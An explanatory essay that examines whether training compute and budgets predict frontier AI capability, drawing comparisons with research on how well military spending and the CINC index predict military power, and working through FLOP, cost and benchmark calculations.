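# Whether Training Compute and Budgets Predict Frontier AI Capability

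## What is being predicted, and from what

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Analysts use it, along with the money that pays for it, to judge how strong the leading AI developers are, much as they use military budgets to judge the strength of states. Compute and spending are easy to observe, and they serve as proxies for frontier capability, which is not. Frontier capability is what the most capable models existing at a given date can do.

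It is reasonable to predict capability from training compute and budgets, because bigger training runs have on the whole produced better models, and big runs need chips, electricity and money, all of which leave traces that outsiders can count. But those counts can be wrong. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some frontier models, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had typically assumed. Outsiders had a fair idea of what these models could do because they could try them, but they had misjudged how much compute went into training them.

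### How developers make a model, and where the computation goes

A language model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets their values. The developer starts with random numbers and runs the model over a huge body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because these all help it predict the next token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that this simple process produces.

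Post-training is everything after that, most importantly reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Kaplan describes this as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Using the trained model also takes computation, called inference compute. A model that reasons at length before it answers often answers better, so the same trained model can show quite different levels of ability depending on how much inference compute its user is willing to pay for.

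Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training takes about 6, because it also involves working out corrections to the parameters, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the prediction itself. Both figures apply only to the "active" parameters, which are the ones the model uses for a given token.

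In a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the analyst Vladimir Nesov applied the rule to one generation of Anthropic's Opus models. Nesov guessed that the model might have 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens of training text for each of them, or 27 trillion tokens in total. Training would then take 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13), or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Before Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26, about four times as much. Nesov had worked from the prices Anthropic charges and from assumptions about how fully its chips are used, and both guesses fit that evidence tolerably well. An error of this size is probably normal for a careful outsider.

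The rule covers pretraining. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder for outsiders to estimate, because it depends on how many attempts the model makes and how long each one runs, and developers publish little about either. Training compute should include both stages, and backslashN reports that Anthropic confirmed its figure includes both.

A training budget expresses training compute in money, which adds an ambiguity. It may cover only the final run, or it may also include earlier failed runs, small experiments, staff, and data. These totals differ greatly, so two developers' budgets can't be meaningfully compared if one is narrow and the other broad. Outsiders mostly don't know how developers divide their computing power between final runs, failed runs, and experiments, though the developers themselves do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside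 frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report this breakdown.

### Pretraining loss

Developers closely watch the pretraining loss, a measure that links the operations used in training to the abilities that result. Ryan Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains it as average surprise. If a model gave the true next token a probability p, its surprise in bits is −log2 p, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. The loss over just those two tokens would be 2 bits. Developers measure the loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, and lower is better. They often quote perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

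Pachocki wants laboratories to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. Its advantage is that it reflects better methods as well as more compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) identifies its main weaknesses. Loss covers only pretraining, and it can't be safely compared between laboratories that split text into tokens differently or test on different text.

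### Effective compute

A count of FLOP treats an operation in 2022 and an operation in 2026 as equal, although the later one buys far more. Better algorithms and better data cut the training compute that a fixed level of capability requires, by several times a year on most estimates. To put runs from different years on one footing, researchers use effective compute, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines as follows:

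effective compute = efficiency factor × training compute

Suppose that reaching a certain test score takes 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and that a year later it takes 2.5 × 10^24 with improved methods. The efficiency factor is then 4. A developer that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP with the 2025 methods has an effective compute of 8 × 10^25, measured in 2024 operations. A rival that uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP with the 2024 methods has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25, so its model is weaker even though it used 2.5 times as many operations.

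The formula assumes that an improvement multiplies the value of compute by the same factor in small and large runs, which Epoch AI warns is too simple. Effective compute is also an awkward predictor because outsiders estimate the efficiency factor from how capable models turned out to be, given the compute used to train them, and capability is what they are trying to predict. Nobody can work out the factor from a power bill or a satellite picture of a data centre. A developer is better placed because it can try a new method in small runs first.

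### Putting a number on capability

Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, but each benchmark can only distinguish models within a narrow range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 was a much better model. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top and its scores no longer distinguish them. This happens fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions a benchmark on which AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to saturation in fifteen months.

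The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks and is meant to measure a wider range of capability than any one of them can. Epoch AI fits one statistical model to all the available scores to estimate both how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is, so analysts can compare AI models that share no benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, and only differences between scores carry meaning. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports scores of about 126 for the GPT-4 of March 2023 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which led in September 2026.

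Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test, and it has similar drawbacks. A model that excels in one field may score low overall. Developers can also tune their models to the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are. The older scores are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's table, the confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, which includes the scores of both GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

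METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure of capability that needs less explaining, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR has skilled people do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model about eight times on every task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person an hour, though the model may finish them in minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports a stricter horizon, for 80% success.

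*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months for six years. The trend has since sped up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that METR's November 2026 update put the best models' horizon at about a human work week, with a doubling every 3.6 months.

METR's chart is better evidence of how fast AI time horizons are growing than of how long they are. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth rate also needs careful interpretation,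 because William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time horizon also saturates, like any benchmark. Earlier in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, about as far as METR could then measure without new tasks.

The two measures agree reasonably well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores, the basis of the ECI, accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, which would mean the horizon doubles about every four months. Both measures rest on tasks that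 a computer can grade, so they could well agree and still both be wrong about work that calls for judgement.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that compute predicts capability can mean that ranking developers, or states, by compute correctly ranks them by capability at one date. It can also mean that the amount of compute developers will have in two years can be used to forecast how capable the frontier will be then. Regulators often want to know something else, whether a particular model has passed a dangerous level of capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify certain capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training build and deploy biological or chemical weapons, and then test for them.

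Better methods undermine some of these three uses more than others. Suppose every developer's efficiency improves fourfold each year. Ranking developers by compute still works, since the factor is the same for everyone. Forecasting is barely affected, because a steady gain is already part of the trend. But a danger threshold expressed in FLOP quickly goes out of date. If reaching some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, it will take only about 6 × 10^24 in two years.

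Ranking models by size fails when models of the same date use different methods, which happens even within one company. On Mowshowitz's reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in this period came from post-training, but GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was an exception that was better because it was larger. A ranking by size would have put it above the reasoning model o1, released ten weeks earlier, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the ECI and o1 scored 142, with confidence intervals that do not overlap.

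Differences of this kind may average out in forecasting, but a change in the pace of progress makes forecasts less accurate. A forecast based on compute also has to beat one based only on the date. Date-based forecasts have done well for long stretches because the ECI frontier has risen along nearly straight lines, but its slope sometimes changes. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the pretraining loss in OpenAI's published figures has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

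Loss falls so smoothly as compute grows that developers can extrapolate it very accurately, but it is a poor proxy for performance on a given task. Two models with nearly the same loss may perform very differently, as Arkil Patel (2026) notes. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, by Mowshowitz's account, but the two models' ECI scores are 26 points apart.

Models can become more capable while their pretraining loss stays the same, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a level of loss as a danger threshold. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that at constant pretraining loss, open-weight reasoning models gain on the ECI about half as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov does not assume, a limit on how low loss could go would slow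 capability growth without stopping it, and models just within the limit would be more dangerous each year.

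## How well military budgets predict military power

Political scientists used resources as a proxy for power long before AI analysts did, and the proxy has performed poorly when tested against two centuries of wars and disputes. States that spend more on their forces win only slightly more often, and the most widely used index of national power predicts the winner of a dispute barely better than guessing. These results are poor partly because of how researchers have to test the proxy, so spending is probably a better guide to power than the tests suggest.

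### Why scholars count resources

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as a relation in which A has power over B if A can make B act differently than B otherwise would. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online course text on conflict research, explains that this is hard to measure because a researcher would need to know what B would have done if A had left it alone, and there is almost never a way to find out when A and B are countries. The international relations theorist Hans Morgenthau took a more practical approach and listed nine components of national power, ranging from geography, population and industrial capacity to national morale and the quality of diplomacy. Most researchers since then have followed his approach, but they count only the components that can be measured numerically and mostly ignore morale and diplomacy.

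Resource figures are also useful because they are available before a war starts. A government deciding whether to resist a stronger neighbour needs an estimate in advance, and the skill of each side's generals may not become clear until the fighting begins.

### The Composite Index of National Capability

Most studies of conflict measure power with the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It comes from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set that covers the years 1816 to 2022 and has six figures for each state in each year. These are military expenditure, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. Each figure becomes a share of the world total, and the index is the plain average of the six shares:

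CINC = (spending share + personnel share + steel share + energy share + population share + urban population share) / 6

Suppose a state has 30% of the world's military spending, 10% of its military personnel, 5% of its steel production, 15% of its energy consumption, 4% of its population and 5% of its urban population. Its CINC is the average of these six shares, 11.5%. If the state doubles its military budget and no other state changes anything, its share of world spending rises to 46% and its CINC rises to 14.2%, an increase of less than a quarter.

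CINC only partly measures spending. Four of its six components describe latent power, meaning the people and industry that a state could turn to military use in a long war. The equal weights are also arbitrary, since a 1% share of the world's city dwellers counts as much as a 1% share of its military spending.

Correlates of War also warns users that the quality of its data varies greatly from state to state and year to year, and that a mistake in one component can distort the whole score. In an earlier version, a typing error gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million, which raised its CINC from 0.05 to 0.11. Military spending data are particularly troublesome. *Measuring Arms* (Barnum, Fariss and colleagues, 2025) says that missing values and measurement error in these data threaten the validity of existing findings, and it presents a new data set that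 combines many sources and fills the gaps with statistical estimates.

Even perfect data would leave out much of what affects military power. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that broad measures such as CINC and GDP are poor predictors of the outcome of specific conflicts. One of its cases is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Russia was the much larger power, but it had to supply its army in Manchuria over a single railway line across Siberia, and it lost. The article attributes such results to doctrine, readiness, geopolitical constraints and the ability to project power over distance, none of which CINC includes.

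Researchers have proposed several rivals to CINC. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, they all correlate strongly with one another, so the choice between them is unlikely to make a large difference to a study. But they could agree with one another and still measure power poorly, so researchers also need to compare them with the results of real contests.

### Tests against wars and disputes

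*The Poverty of Statistics* (Ludvík, 2015) compares military spending before the war and peacetime army size as predictors of victory in nine conflicts between great powers over the previous 160 years. The side that had spent more won six of the nine, while the side with the larger army won only four.

Ludvík concludes that the relationship is blurry, but nine wars are too few to show even that. The higher spender would have a 16% chance of winning exactly six of the nine if spending made no difference, and an 18% chance if higher spenders really won 80% of such wars, so the result fits both possibilities about equally well.

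Great powers have fought too few wars to give a larger sample, so other researchers use militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as battles. The standard measure is the capability ratio, one side's CINC score divided by the sum of both sides' scores. If A has a CINC of 0.12 and B has 0.04, the ratio for A is 0.75. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that this ratio predicts how disputes end barely better than random guessing.

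One likely reason is that the outcome of many disputes depends on how much each side cares. In the Cod Wars, a series of confrontations over fishing rights, Iceland had no army and only a few coastguard ships to face the Royal Navy. Britain could easily have won a war, but the fishing rights were not worth fighting one, and it gave way in 1976. The capability ratio could predict very well who would win an all-out war and still fail to predict the outcome of disputes like this.

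Carroll and Kenkel also show that the index discards useful information. They gave the six components of CINC to a machine-learning program as separate inputs and trained it on past disputes to find the best way to combine them. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score is the estimated probability that A would win if A and B fought. They report that it predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio does, though both come from the same data. The capability ratio predicts so poorly that the DOE score could still be inaccurate despite this large improvement. But the improvement does mean that much of the index's failure comes from averaging six shares with equal weights, and that resources have more to do with the outcome than CINC would suggest.

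The choice of measure can also affect other research. Carroll and Kenkel replaced the standard measure with DOE scores in 18 earlier analyses that had used it as a control, and the models usually fitted better, including on data not used to fit them. They also repeated a 2008 study of how power relates to conflict and reached a different conclusion from the original. These results suggest that the measures are not roughly interchangeable.

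These results are only indirect evidence against military spending as a predictor, because spending makes up one sixth of CINC. They also do not rule out that some other measure of resources would predict military power better than either spending or CINC.

### Wealth, weapons and skill

Critics often say that CINC and GDP overstate the power of poor, populous countries. In 1839 China had a far larger economy than Britain, but it lost the Opium War that began that year. A large population supplies soldiers and taxes, but it also consumes most of what it produces, and a government can't spend that part on its armed forces.

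The political scientist Michael Beckley proposed in 2018 that scholars correct for this by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. Suppose one country has a billion people and a GDP of $2 trillion, or $2,000 per head, and another has 50 million people and a GDP of $1 trillion, or $20,000 per head. The second country has half the GDP of the first, but on Beckley's measure it is five times as powerful.

There is good evidence that wealth per head matters in combat. Across several hundred battles fought from 1898 to 1987, the side with the more advanced economy regularly fought better than its poorer opponent. But this doesn't show that multiplication is the right correction. Another measure, surplus domestic product, is GDP minus the cost of keeping the population alive at bare subsistence. If subsistence costs $1,000 per head, the large country in the example has a surplus of $1 trillion and the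 small one has $950 billion. Both measures correct for the same problem, but their results differ by a factor of five.

Other scholars want to count weapons. Souva (2023) argues in *Material military power* that the common measures focus on latent power and count major weapon systems only indirectly, so their results often look implausible. Souva's measure covers 1865 to 2019 and rests mainly on armaments, including warships, aircraft, land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. It seems clearly better for judging a war that might start soon, because armies begin a war with the weapons they have, but it is less suited to judging one that might last five years.

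A weapons count also doesn't measure how well an army uses its weapons, which Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) is usually what decides battles. Modern firepower destroys almost anything in the open, so Biddle holds that armies succeed when they disperse, use cover, combine infantry with tanks and artillery, and keep reserves well behind the front. In Operation Goodwood, in Normandy in July 1944, the British attacked with heavy bomber support and many more tanks than the Germans had. But the Germans had arranged their defences in great depth, and they stopped the attack within days and destroyed several hundred British tanks.

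How armies use their forces helps explain why battles turned out as they did, but it has not led to good forecasts. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history for lessons about combat, notes that Biddle called the record of such predictions "poor". Biddle thought the numerical methods were no better established. Military planners have long used a rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Lanchester theory predicts the result of a battle from equations for each side's losses, and in its best-known form, doubling an army's size quadruples its fighting strength. According to the Dupuy Institute, no one has found empirical support for either the rule or the theory.

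Comparing spending with perfect knowledge of skill and tactics is therefore unfair, because nobody has that knowledge before a war. Spending predicts military power poorly, but so do the other predictors a government could use.

### What 12% more spending is worth

In *Military Spending and War*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) found that a 12% rise in a state's military spending goes with a 0.52% rise in its probability of victory. In their data, 12% is the average size of the year-to-year change in spending.

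That is even less than it sounds, because the 0.52% is relative to the average. The countries in the sample won 61% of the time, so the estimate means that 12% more spending goes with a rise from 61% to about 61.3%. The calculation comes from a straight-line fit:

probability of winning = constant + 0.0283 × ln(military spending)

Since ln(1.12) is 0.113, a 12% rise adds 0.0032, or about a third of a percentage point. (One passage in the paper links the 0.52% to a 1% rise, but the coefficient shows that 12% is correct.) By the same formula, doubling the budget adds 2 percentage points, and a tenfold increase adds 6.5. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the tenfold increase runs from zero to about 13 points. Spending accounts for 3% of the variation in who won.

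The sample has 193 cases, each one country in one conflict. Benmelech and Monteiro began with all armed conflicts since the late 1940s in which at least one party was a government and fighting killed at least 25 people in a year. They left out the roughly 70% of these conflicts that had no clear victor. Most conflicts in the wider data set were between governments and rebels, whose budgets are typically unknown.

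The formula therefore doesn't include the opponent's spending. It mostly compares governments that spend a lot with governments that spend little, in different wars, against different enemies, and in different decades. Comparing the two sides of the same war would be a better way to find out whether the side with the bigger budget usually wins. Benmelech and Monteiro made a comparison of this kind as a check. Higher spending was still associated with victory, but the link was statistically significant only when they added up spending over a longer period before the end of the war.

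The 0.52% estimate also does not show that spending causes victory. When Benmelech and Monteiro study whether spending prevents conflict, they compare each country with itself over time and adjust for worldwide changes from year to year. They do neither in their main estimate for victory, because too few countries fought several wars with a clear result. They argue that the true effect is probably larger than their estimate, because rivals tend to respond to a military build-up with one of their own, which cancels part of the advantage, and because the sample contains only the conflicts that spending failed to prevent.

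Both points are reasonable, but a bias in the other direction may be just as large. By Benmelech and Monteiro's figures, GDP and GDP per head account for 81% of the variation in military spending. Countries with big military budgets are usually rich, with better roads, schools, hospitals and industry, and the battle evidence suggests that rich countries fight better. Some of the 0.52% is likely to be the effect of wealth, so the estimate may not be a lower limit.

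Spending has a much clearer link with casualties. When Benmelech and Monteiro compared countries in the same conflict, a country that had spent 12% more over the preceding years had 3.4% fewer battle deaths. At that rate, doubling the budget would correspond to about 18% fewer deaths. They caution that their method probably exaggerates the link because it treats the total number of deaths in a conflict as fixed, so one side's smaller losses automatically count as larger losses for the others. Still, larger budgets plausibly do more to protect soldiers than to win wars, since armour, air support and good field hospitals save lives even when they don't bring victory closer.

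### The case for spending

Better evidence that material strength predicts victory comes from full-scale wars between states. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and relative military capability as explanations of who wins such wars, and found that all three contribute but that military capability is the most powerful and consistent predictor. This is compatible with what Carroll and Kenkel found, because militarized disputes often end when one side decides the matter is not worth a fight, while wars between states are more often fought to a result. Military capability could also be the best of the three predictors and still predict poorly.

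A more general defence of spending as a predictor is that wars are a biased sample of disputes. Governments can compare their forces before fighting, and if one side is obviously much stronger, the other usually gives way. Suppose there are 100 disputes in which one side outspends the other ten to one, and that the bigger spender would win a war in 95 of them. In 90 of those 95, the weaker side expects to lose and concedes. In the other five, it fights out of pride or miscalculation and loses. In the remaining five disputes, the side that spends less has a hidden advantage, such as difficult terrain or a secret ally, and it fights and wins. There would then be ten wars, with five victories for each side. Researchers who studied only those wars would conclude that a tenfold spending advantage made no difference, even though the bigger spender would have won 95 of the 100 disputes if all of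 them had led to war.

The strength of this effect in practice is hard to judge. Benmelech and Monteiro found that a 12% rise in military spending goes with a 2% lower chance of conflict ten years later, which suggests that budgets do prevent some wars. *The Balance of Power and War* reports that between 1816 and 2014, pairs of countries with very unequal CINC scores were less likely to clash than evenly matched pairs, which fits the argument, but the difference was tiny. Carroll and Kenkel repeated the 2008 study and found that conflict is most likely when a state that gets little out of the existing arrangement has far more power than its rival. A strong and dissatisfied state makes larger demands, and apparently the weaker side does not always meet them. So selection hides some of the predictive power of spending, but probably much less than in the example of the 100 quarrels.

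Material resources also matter more the longer a war lasts. In a long war, armies use up their original weapons and trained soldiers, and the side that can replace them faster gains a growing advantage. The United States built about 300,000 military aircraft during the Second World War, roughly four times as many as Japan, and after the first year or so Japan could not replace its losses.

But the same war shows that peacetime budgets can mislead. In 1938 Japan, which was already fighting in China, spent more on its military than the United States did, so an analyst who looked only at budgets would have predicted the wrong winner. Steel and energy would have been better predictors, because the outcome of a long war depends on how much a country can spend once it has to. That is a good argument for including them in CINC, whatever one thinks of the weights.

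### Why spending misleads

States differ greatly in how well they turn money into fighting strength. In 1870 France had a larger military budget and peacetime army than Prussia, but Prussia and its German allies decisively defeated it within months. Ludvík uses the case to argue that military power comes from the ability to adapt to modern warfare. Prussia had a professional general staff, detailed plans for moving troops by rail, and a system of trained reserves that let it multiply its army in weeks, while French reservists wandered across the country looking for their regiments. Military budgets would have reflected little of this difference, since planning a railway timetable costs almost nothing.

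Budgets also measure a single year's spending, whereas an army fights with what it has built up over decades. Suppose that all military spending goes on equipment and that a tenth of the equipment wears out each year. A country that has long spent $100 billion a year will own about $1,000 billion worth, and a rival that has long spent $50 billion a year will own about $500 billion worth. If the rival triples its budget to $150 billion, it will outspend the first country by half, but a year later its equipment will be worth only about $600 billion. Budgets can be just as misleading when a military power declines. Russia's military spending fell in the 1990s to a small fraction of the Soviet Union's, but Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads, so no other state could safely treat it as a minor power.

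The difference between annual and accumulated spending may matter little on average. When Benmelech and Monteiro replaced a single year's spending with the total over five or ten years, the link with victory hardly changed, and spending still accounted for only 3% of the variation. Most countries that spend a lot this year also spent a lot ten years ago, so one year's budget is usually a tolerable guide to accumulated spending. It is a poor guide for countries that have recently made large changes to their spending, which are often the ones analysts most want to understand.

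Price differences also distort spending comparisons, because a dollar buys more soldiers in a poor country than in a rich one. If one government pays its soldiers $5,000 a year and another pays $50,000, the first can employ as many soldiers for a tenth of the wage bill. Benmelech and Monteiro adjust for inflation by expressing all spending in 2015 dollars, but this does not correct for price differences between countries. Using one country's prices for every army creates other problems. During the Cold War, the CIA estimated what it would cost the United States to reproduce the Soviet armed forces, valuing Soviet conscripts, who received a few roubles a month, at American rates of pay. When the United States moved to an all-volunteer force and raised its soldiers' wages, the estimate of Soviet spending rose too, even though the Soviet army had not changed.

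The same army can be overwhelming against one opponent and ineffective against another. In 2003 the United States and its allies defeated Iraq's regular army in about three weeks. The war in Afghanistan lasted twenty years and ended with the Taliban back in power, although the United States vastly outspent the Taliban throughout. American forces were built to destroy tanks, aircraft and headquarters, and the Taliban had few of these. The Taliban also only had to hold out until the Americans left. No single number for American power could be right for both wars, however accurate the spending figures. This limits every index that gives each country one score, including those based on wealth or weapons.

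### Military budgets and AI training budgets

AI training budgets resemble military budgets in that developers differ in what they get for their money, draw on chips, data and know-how from earlier years, and pay different prices for computation. There are two large differences. First, anyone with access to a finished AI model can test it directly, and researchers can compare strong and weak models on the same tasks as often as they like, whereas armies show what they can do mainly in wars, which are rare and happen only when neither side gives way. Second, a military advantage in training and organisation can last for decades, but a developer with better training methods may have only a short time before its rivals catch up, because these methods spread quickly through published papers, openly released models and staff who change employers.

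## From money to training compute

A developer turns money into training compute by buying or renting chips and running them for weeks or months. Developers pay different prices for chips, use different fractions of the chips' capacity, and spend different shares of their budgets on the final training run. So a developer with twice its rival's budget may well have used less compute to train its best model.

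### The calculation

Every AI chip has a peak speed, the number of operations it could perform each second if it never had to wait for data. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting, either for their own memory or for other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that goes into useful training arithmetic. Training compute is then

FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

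and the bill is the number of chip-hours times the price of one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same relation to get from compute to cost:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Analysts still use Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, as their standard unit. Its peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, one chip performs about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 94 million chip-hours, or three months on 43,000 chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the price renters were actually paying in mid-October. At that price, the run costs about $257 million.

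The result is sensitive to both assumptions. The median advertised price in the same week was $3.53. Denain and Wu allow for prices from $1.50 to $3.00 and pretraining utilisation from 15% to 35%.

| Price per chip-hour | Utilisation | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 35% | $120 million |
| $2.74 | 30% | $257 million |
| $3.53 | 30% | $330 million |
| $2.74 | 15% | $513 million |
| $3.00 | 15% | $562 million |

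Within Denain and Wu's ranges alone, one developer could pay 4.7 times as much as another for exactly the same number of operations.

Reinforcement learning costs more per operation than pretraining because chips have lower utilisation when a model generates text than when it learns from it. The model spends much of the reinforcement learning stage generating attempts at tasks, one token at a time. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% in the body of their article but 1% to 10% in its appendix, so the figure is not well established. If half of the 10^26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the cost of the run would double.

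The cost of a training run also depends on the number format. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that can train in 8 bits without harming the model pays about half as much for the run, if utilisation stays the same.

Newer chips are faster but not always cheaper per operation. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of Nvidia's newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the closely related GB200 as 2.53 H100s, based on peak 8-bit speed. If the B200 is about as fast as the GB200, renters pay $3.76 for the equivalent of one H100-hour, which is more than renting an H100 for an hour costs. The newer chips also have more memory, which can raise utilisation, and large developers with long contracts may pay much less than these rental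 rates.

Companies that own their data centres can pay less still. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Filled with GB200s, it would hold the equivalent of up to 1.2 million H100s. If everything in it lasted five years and ran constantly, compute equivalent to one H100 would cost a dollar an hour or a little less, before interest. Google owns its chips, so it could get two or three times as much compute for its money as a developer that rents at October's market price.

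### What a training budget includes

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Developers also pay for failed runs, experiments, staff, data, and the compute used to generate synthetic training data with existing models. Reported totals often include money for chips to serve the finished model to customers.

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-studied case. Press reports put its training compute at $3 billion and its research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which would put research compute at $2 billion in 2024 and total research and development compute at $5 billion. Serving customers cost another $1.8 billion. The final training runs for the models that came out of that year's work cost only about $500 million, most of it probably for GPT-4.5. These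 numbers are not fully reliable because they come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Developer | R&D compute spending over a year | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
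|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

Z.ai spent about 50% more than MiniMax on R&D compute, but MiniMax apparently spent more on final training runs. The second comparison is far from certain because the share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending that went to final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, that share falls to about 12%.

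Developers behind the frontier should in theory need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked for the leaders or train on the output of the leaders' models. MiniMax fits this theory and Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu reasonably decline to draw a conclusion from three companies. They also note that chips sit idle more during experiments than during final runs. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

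The share can also change quickly within one company. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and everything else. "Anthropic's budget" could therefore reasonably mean its total spending ($9.7 billion), its compute spending ($6.8 billion) or its R&D compute spending ($4.1 billion), and none of these is the cost of a training run.

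In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how it had divided its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. About 6% went to safety research. News outlets disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, while IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes it as safety's share of the compute within AI-driven research. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic considers its estimates conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capability.

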